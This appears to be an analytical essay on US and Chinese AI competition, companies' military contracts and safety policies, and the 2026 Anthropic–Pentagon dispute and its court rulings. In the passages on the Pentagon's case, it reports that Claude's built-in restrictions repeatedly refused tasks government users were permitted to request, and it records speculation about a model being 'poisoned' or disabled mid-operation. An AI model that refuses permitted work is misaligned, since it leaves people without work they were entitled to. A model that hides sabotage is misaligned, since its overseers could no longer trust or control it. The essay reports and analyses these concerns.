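When a company refuses a military contract, the buyer can go to someone else. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, which then used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter the following spring, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or other technology mainly intended to injure people. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

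The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, whose refusal mainly changed which companies did the work. Palantir became a main supplier, and by 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had risen to about $1.3 billion.

The Pentagon may need only one willing supplier, in which case refusals block a project only if every capable company refuses. Suppose four companies could do a job, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing it, whatever the others decide. All four will refuse only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Adding a fifth company with the same odds lowers the figure to about 33 per cent. Each company can reasonably conclude that its own refusal will probably lose it the contract without preventing the weapon.

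Three large developers loosened their limits in 13 months.

| Company | Earlier limit | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. | In January 2024 it removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. | Some national security work fits its mission, such as helping a Pentagon agency to protect widely used software. |
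| **Meta** | The terms for its Llama models, which anyone can download, forbade military use. | In November 2024 it made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. | American open models should succeed over those from China and elsewhere. |
| **Google** | Its 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons. | In February 2025 it dropped the pledge. | Democracies should lead in AI, and companies that share their values should support national security. |

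Meta's and Google's explanations depended on a rival, unlike OpenAI's. Meta made its announcement three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot for military use on an older Llama model. Meta said the researchers had no permission. Its licence had therefore kept out law-abiding American contractors while Chinese researchers ignored it, which is a strong argument against a limit that only one side observes. Meta did not conclude that this was also an argument against releasing the model to everyone, though it is.

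In a blog post explaining Google's rule change, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. This reasoning resembles that of a status-quo state, but other explanations also fit the timing. OpenAI and Meta had already begun allowing military users, so Google may have been following its competitors. The war in Ukraine had made defence work more respectable. A new president had also just taken office, and the AI Now Institute expected his administration to want the industry to serve state interests more closely. The institute notes that Google changed its rules despite continuing protests by its employees.

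Some companies, including Palantir, had no such limits to give up. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told investors in early 2025 that the company was there to "scare our enemies and, on occasion, kill them". Businesses like Palantir gain customers when governments become more fearful.

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop ways of using frontier models in national security. The full $200 million equalled about 2 per cent of OpenAI's annual sales, which were then running at about $10 billion, and well under a tenth of 1 per cent of Google's. The companies may have cared more about later contracts, or about their standing with a government that could regulate them, than about this money.

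Buying from four companies also gave the Pentagon more bargaining power, since it could turn to the others if one insisted on limits. Anthropic later did insist on limits, in a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies' policies on dangerous AI reflect the same fear. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

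If every company had such a clause and obeyed it, the last condition would prevent them from lowering their safety standards step by step in response to one another, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But one careless developer without the clause could lead all the others to lower their standards to just above its own. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it sounds. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total risk, so the condition becomes easier to meet just when the pressure to loosen standards is greatest. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

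In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the earlier policy, Semafor reports, the company would stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and blames "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would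 lose its ability to do safety research.

The policy also states that this situation "has not yet arisen". OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its rules if a rival did something dangerous, whereas Anthropic loosened its own because it expected to need the freedom later. Robert Work's question about the Terminators rested on the same kind of forecast. Anthropic's argument may be correct, but any developer that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and most developers probably think so.

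More hopefully, the new policy adds commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standard. This is a sensible approach to a trust dilemma because rivals can expect Anthropic to return their restraint. Its value depends on how Anthropic would gain that confidence. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.

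In February, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, and in November it paused releases without having promised to. A written policy is an unreliable guide to what a company will do. Rivals deciding whether to slow down need to know what the company will do next month, and they can infer little from a pause it can end at any time.

### Selling the race

Companies also influence how governments see the race. *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how the technology industry has used fear of China to seek military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. *The New Yorker* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. An official later concluded that "it was just being used as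 a sales pitch".

Other companies sold to the Pentagon more directly. Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale, later told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That seems inconsistent with the estimates for 2020, in which the two armed forces devoted similar shares of their budgets to AI, though Wang may have been counting something else. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

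Companies use the argument just as often when they want to avoid a rule. When senators questioned Facebook in 2018 about the misuse of its users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned them about Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute found the same argument used against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

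If lobbying drives the talk of a race, that talk should be most frequent when contracts or rules are at stake, and these examples fit. They are weaker evidence than they appear, since researchers who look for lobbying will naturally find the race story in lobbying documents. A better test would compare how often the same companies mentioned China when contracts or rules were at stake and when they were not. The Transformer article discloses that the researchers have connections of their own. The publication's main funder has close links with Anthropic, though the article lists Amodei among those who promoted the race.

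Politicians have taken up the language of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties who spoke at a May 2025 hearing about the need to beat China. At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds a related belief that American AI companies serve the country's values and interests by building their products. A senator who accepts this will tend to see limiting the companies as harming the country.

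Invoking a race with China helps companies get a hearing but does not guarantee the result. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Yet in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although lobbyists had invoked China to defend the ban. California's governor did veto the AI bill SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever their use. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, also raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

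The companies reply that the competition is real. DeepSeek soon matched OpenAI's o1, and American developers fear that freely downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap. Amodei wants the industry to slow down but still insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Nothing suggests that these concerns are merely a sales pitch, and DeepSeek can take customers from its rivals whatever the Chinese government intends. But competition from Chinese companies does not show that the government is racing to superintelligence, which is the claim Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes.

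Companies use the same international rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back Chinese developers, while Nvidia opposes them. Both may be sincere, but each recommends what suits its business. Both tell ministers that the race is urgent, but their conflicting advice is much less helpful in deciding how to win it.

Rendall and colleagues also worry that talk of a race could push China into one. Chinese officials can read OpenAI's submission too, and they have no particular reason to dismiss it as a request for cheaper training data.

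### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies could escape their dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, as states might by treaty, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Its central rule bans competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products could be such an agreement. Felstead (2026) raised the problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated pause.

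A good motive may not be enough to make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. The case concerned prices rather than the pace of research, so it does not settle what AI companies may do, but a cautious lawyer would take it into account.

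On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, on behalf of subscribers across the country.

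*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the subscribers' argument that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, which would reduce the value of a subscription. The companies will probably answer that replying warmly to an essay is not an agreement. Courts generally allow competitors to act alike if each decides for itself, and to ask the government together for new rules. The subscribers also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, the one course that the statement's signatories said competition discouraged.

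Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and wrote that the government need not take part in talks between companies but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant safety work that each company does alone. But companies would have to discuss a joint limit on speed with each other, and even a weak lawsuit may persuade their lawyers to keep researchers from doing so.

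The case against a waiver is respectable. Karpf asks why the leading company should set the pace, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company in third place, or a Chinese one, could see this as an offer to keep everyone in their current positions, with Anthropic and the United States ahead. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Government rules would also be easier to defend than limits negotiated by the leading companies, because those left out could at least vote or sue.

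Trump rejected the calls for regulation and instead signed an accord with six AI companies on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could give each company some assurance that its rivals were not neglecting safety, but no assurance that they would slow down if it did.

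A waiver could let American companies coordinate with one another, but DeepSeek and Moonshot AI would remain outside the arrangement unless the Chinese government agreed to something similar. Amodei leaves such an agreement to the third step of his plan, in which the United States and other democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments and find a way to check that they comply.

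## How governments press the companies that supply them

Google lost a contract when it gave up Project Maven, but it could still sell to the rest of the government. When Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand in February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. If fear of China caused that reaction, the security dilemma was affecting a private company. But the Pentagon may also have wanted to settle who decides how the armed forces use AI, a question that would exist even without a rival.

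### Six means of pressure

| Means | How it works |
|---|---|
| **Contracts** | The government makes its terms a condition of payment, and can buy from a competitor if a company refuses them. |
| **Classified work** | Staff, buildings and software need security approval, which only the government can give or withdraw. |
| **Exclusion from the supply chain** | The government bars a company's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. |
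| **The Defense Production Act** | The president can order a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. |
| **Export controls** | A company needs a licence before it lets foreigners have certain technology. |
| **Duties to assist** | Courts or intelligence agencies order a company to hand over data or give technical help. |

A company that gives up government work no longer has to worry about losing contracts or clearances. Exclusion from military supply chains can still hurt it, because many of its private customers also sell to the military and may drop a supplier that endangers their own contracts.

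Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Trump used it in 2020 to obtain ventilators, and Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their largest training runs. Neither president used it to make a company remove safety limits from software. A company could argue that an order to supply an existing product does not require it to build a less restricted one.

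A similar question, whether companies must help the government, is still open. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI found another way into the phone before a higher court could rule.

Export controls can affect sales at home as well as abroad, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A company that cannot tell which users are foreign nationals may have to withdraw a product from everyone.

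### The two limits Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The fullest public account of what went wrong is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic's rules let defence users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later one of the four $200 million contracts it awarded in 2025.

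In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy, the memo containing the phrase "speed wins", made a clause to that effect compulsory in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

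"All lawful uses" covers a lot. No American law bans autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement and a review by senior officials, but does not require a person to approve each strike. Government agencies can also buy data about Americans' movements from commercial brokers without a warrant. Dario Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Better models could remove his objection about reliability but would strengthen the one about surveillance.

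### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier's products from defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

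The two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that the government needs it. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, because threats that frighten the other side can win a concession even if they are inconsistent.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, neither side wanted these uses, and they disagreed about whether a company could put the limits in a contract.

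The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Two days earlier, he had signed the memo that described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. The military was also still using Claude in the war against Iran, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026).

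More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion is ten times the full value of its Pentagon contract, so the penalty for refusing would be far greater than the loss of the contract.

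Such a penalty also makes other companies less likely to refuse. In the earlier example, four companies that each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing a job would all refuse about 41 per cent of the time. If fear of a designation lowers each company's chance of refusing to 50 per cent, all four would refuse only about 6 per cent of the time.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, and a third against automated high-stakes decisions such as social-credit scoring. It planned to protect these red lines partly by running the models only in the cloud, keeping control of its safety software, and having its own security-cleared engineers stay involved.

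OpenAI argued that running its models only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these need software on board. A drone does need onboard software if it loses its radio link, but while the link works it could take instructions from a model in a data centre.

The published part of OpenAI's contract forbids using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Pentagon policy allows some autonomous weapons, this adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules. OpenAI replied that the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if a later secretary relaxes them. This would limit the Pentagon only if OpenAI could find out about a breach and were willing to enforce the contract.

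Many users and employees objected. On 2 March, OpenAI added a promise that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". He was not neutral, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. But if OpenAI's protections were as strong as it said, it is hard to see why the Pentagon would not accept similar ones from Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI tied its limits to the government's own rules, while Anthropic insisted on setting its own.

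### What contractors had to remove

Read literally, Hegseth's announcement barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose such a boycott. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a narrower order. It gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and required officials to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defence companies.

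On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation in her case. But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and challenges to that designation go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, that court refused to suspend it. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the danger of interfering in military supply during a war. Contractors therefore spent the summer with one designation blocked and the other in force.

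The government's lawyers had told the court that the blocked designation was quite limited, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from a law firm that advises contractors. They said it applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. Contractors could use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system. That last concession is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a saboteur could do as much harm through code written with Claude as through the model itself.

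### The Pentagon's case

Voters can remove the officials who decide how their country fights, but not Anthropic's executives. The Pentagon sees no reason why an AI company should choose targets when a missile manufacturer does not. If Congress wants to forbid a use of AI, it can pass a law that binds every supplier. If companies set the limits instead, each could write its own rules of war, and soldiers would have to remember which uses each model allowed.

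Michael also gave a practical reason. He testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander facing a swarm of incoming drones has no time to call. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

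The strongest form of this worry applies even to a supplier that bears no ill will. Anthropic trains its models to follow principles the company chooses, and nobody can list in advance every request a model will refuse. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once kept it from doing tasks government users requested. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

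Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming essential to a mission and then reserving control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

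### What Anthropic answered

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that it had not objected to the one Michael cited. Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions would have loosened its limits, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for any other role in military decisions. The limits on defence users were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

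During the lawsuit, the government stopped defending the Pentagon's most dramatic claim, made in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or switch off a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model in future. Lin observed that many defence suppliers could hide something in an update. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

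The best-documented refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had a separate version for national security, with fewer restrictions, so these refusals are weaker evidence of how that version would behave. But it also went through training that shapes its judgement, so it could still refuse an order at a bad moment, as could OpenAI's and Google's models.

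The Pentagon's case is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to tell the rest of the government and every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin remarked at a March hearing, which Hendrix describes, that the Department of Defense could just stop using Claude. The Pentagon answered that this would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' work, but Lin found that ordinary purchasing rules seemed able to deal with that too.

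### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the first designation, the boycott and most agencies' compliance with Trump's ban were unlawful. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A law for national security systems, first passed in the 2011 defence act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
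| **Who can be a risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What counts as a risk** | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also open restrictions on what a product does, whatever the motive |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Notice to the company** | The Pentagon should have given it first, as nothing was urgent | The Pentagon gave it promptly, with a fair chance to respond |

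The two rulings do not conflict over what a supply-chain risk is, because they interpret different words. Under the older law, an adversary must threaten to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin thought a company arguing openly about a contract was doing none of these things. The 2018 law uses "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Both laws include "deny" among the harms that such interference may cause.

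CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. On that reading, a company that controls its product so as to refuse a customer's request is a supply-chain risk. The judges cared about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

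Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who deceive their customers, and that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Much ordinary software has licence terms that limit its use, so the effect she describes could extend well beyond AI. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a different purpose.

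The courts contradict each other on the Pentagon's motive. Lin relied on the order of events. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth then acted the day after Amodei's statement. Michael wrote the Pentagon's four-page justification afterwards, although the department's own rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary. He listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons.

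The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Both motives may have been present. A refusal might have been enough to lose the contract, but the public criticism better explains the scale of the punishment. The appeals court was also reviewing a narrower question, whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain, while Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and an indefensible boycott.

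They also trusted officials to different degrees. Lin accepted that courts owe deference on national security but wanted evidence of a specific danger. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority in Washington held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks of an unreliable weapon against those of an overly restricted one.

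The Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems, so its victory in Washington matters more than its defeat in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

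### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, while the lawsuits continued, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the episode alongside an executive order of the same month. The order asked developers to let the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release. It described the review as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

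Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is, in practice, a licensing system. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight has a strong reason to volunteer. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Nineteen days is a long time in a market where a lead may last only months.

Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so fear of a rival is a more natural explanation here than in the contract dispute. But the government was also fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and it has disclosed little about how it decides which models need scrutiny. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework. Without that information, other developers cannot tell whether the government would have treated them the same way.

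### A request to pause

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

They answered on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

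In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that publishing work on cryptography could break the law on arms exports. Academics kept publishing, and some later agreed to submit their papers to the agency for voluntary review. The agency protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it could want secrecy for either purpose. A weakness that only the United States knows about is useful for spying on China, but if China finds the same weakness, keeping it secret leaves American banks and government departments exposed.

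Because of that second possibility, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slower research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The request also suggests that fear of a rival does not always make a government demand speed, since here it may have led officials to ask two companies to slow down.

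### How Beijing presses its companies

China's government has more power over its companies and less need to argue with them in public. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and two years later set up a commission, with himself as head, to carry it out. The policy opens military contracts to private firms and encourages shared laboratories and standards. It has not turned every Chinese company into an arm of the military, though some American officials describe it as if it had. The need for a commission to promote the policy shows that fusion was incomplete. State-owned groups had long dominated defence work, and private firms struggled to get the necessary licences.

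China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is more directly coercive. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. A Chinese AI company asked for its users' data would have little chance of refusing. But the law concerns intelligence and does not by itself oblige a company to build a targeting system.

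American agencies can compel companies too. Yahoo challenged a surveillance order in a secret court in 2008 and lost. The government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it did not comply. But Yahoo could appeal to independent judges, and Anthropic won an order against a directive from the president. When the Chinese businessman Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, they stopped the record share sale of his company, Ant Group, within two weeks, and Ant had no comparable way to fight them.

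Procurement records give the best public view of what private Chinese firms do for the military. The 343 contracts from 2020 that the Georgetown researchers examined went to 273 suppliers, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. In a later study, their centre examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned groups and their institutes still won the most, but roughly three quarters of the 338 organisations that won more than one contract were newer kinds of supplier without obvious state ownership.

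These records look more like evidence of a market than of conscription, since the firms bid for the work and the army pays them. But they don't show how freely a company chose to bid, and a company that quietly refused would not appear in them. No leading Chinese AI developer has publicly fought its government over military use. Chinese companies may agree with the policy, or they may know that a public fight would hurt them.

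Some firms may also supply the military without choosing to. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in Chinese military procurement records, and accused the company of willingly helping the armed forces. The records alone cannot prove that the company helped willingly, because anyone can download its models. A company that publishes its models this way, in China or elsewhere, has no contract with the military that could limit their use.

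### Rivalry or control?

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned a foreign rival in their posts of 27 February. Trump wrote about who decides how the military fights, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operations. The reasons Lin quotes from Michael's memo concern Anthropic's terms, manner and reliability. In her account of the negotiations, the closest thing to fear of another state is Michael's brief reference to "the threat environment" in one email.

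Fear of falling behind still helped to create the dispute. The "speed wins" strategy made the clause that Anthropic rejected compulsory, and an official who thinks delay is the greater danger will see a supplier's caution as harmful. But the clause applies to every AI service the Pentagon buys, including any used for payroll or travel bookings, where a supplier's restrictions could give a rival little advantage. Such a broad rule is better evidence of a wish for control than of a fear of falling behind.

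The government's behaviour towards Claude likewise suggests that officials wanted the technology but objected to the terms. A department worried mainly about losing a race would be reluctant to expel a model with "exquisite capabilities" in wartime, unless it thought other suppliers could quickly fill the gap. Hegseth did say he had plenty to choose from. Yet in April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports that Lin cites said the NSA had begun using it.

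A rival could still find the dispute alarming, whatever caused it. A Chinese planner cannot inspect American weapons, but can read that the Pentagon rejected a ban on autonomous killing and punished the company that asked for one. Parnell's assurance that the department does not want such weapons would do little to reassure that planner, since the Pentagon had just refused to put that assurance in a contract with an American company.

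## What attempts at restraint show

The Pentagon gave up nothing by offering its assurance about autonomous weapons. More serious attempts at restraint can help show why states compete. If the United States and China arm mainly because they fear each other, reassurance and verification should calm them. If one of them seeks dominance, it is likely to refuse limits that would hold it back, or accept them and cheat.

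This test can mislead. Two frightened governments may both want a limit but fail to agree because they have no way to check it, and their failure would then look like greed. An easy promise also proves little. In *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations*, the Toda Peace Institute recommends that each country start with friendly gestures that carry little political risk at home. Kydd's model suggests that a rival would believe such gestures only if they also carried some military risk.

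### Human control of nuclear weapons

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss military AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

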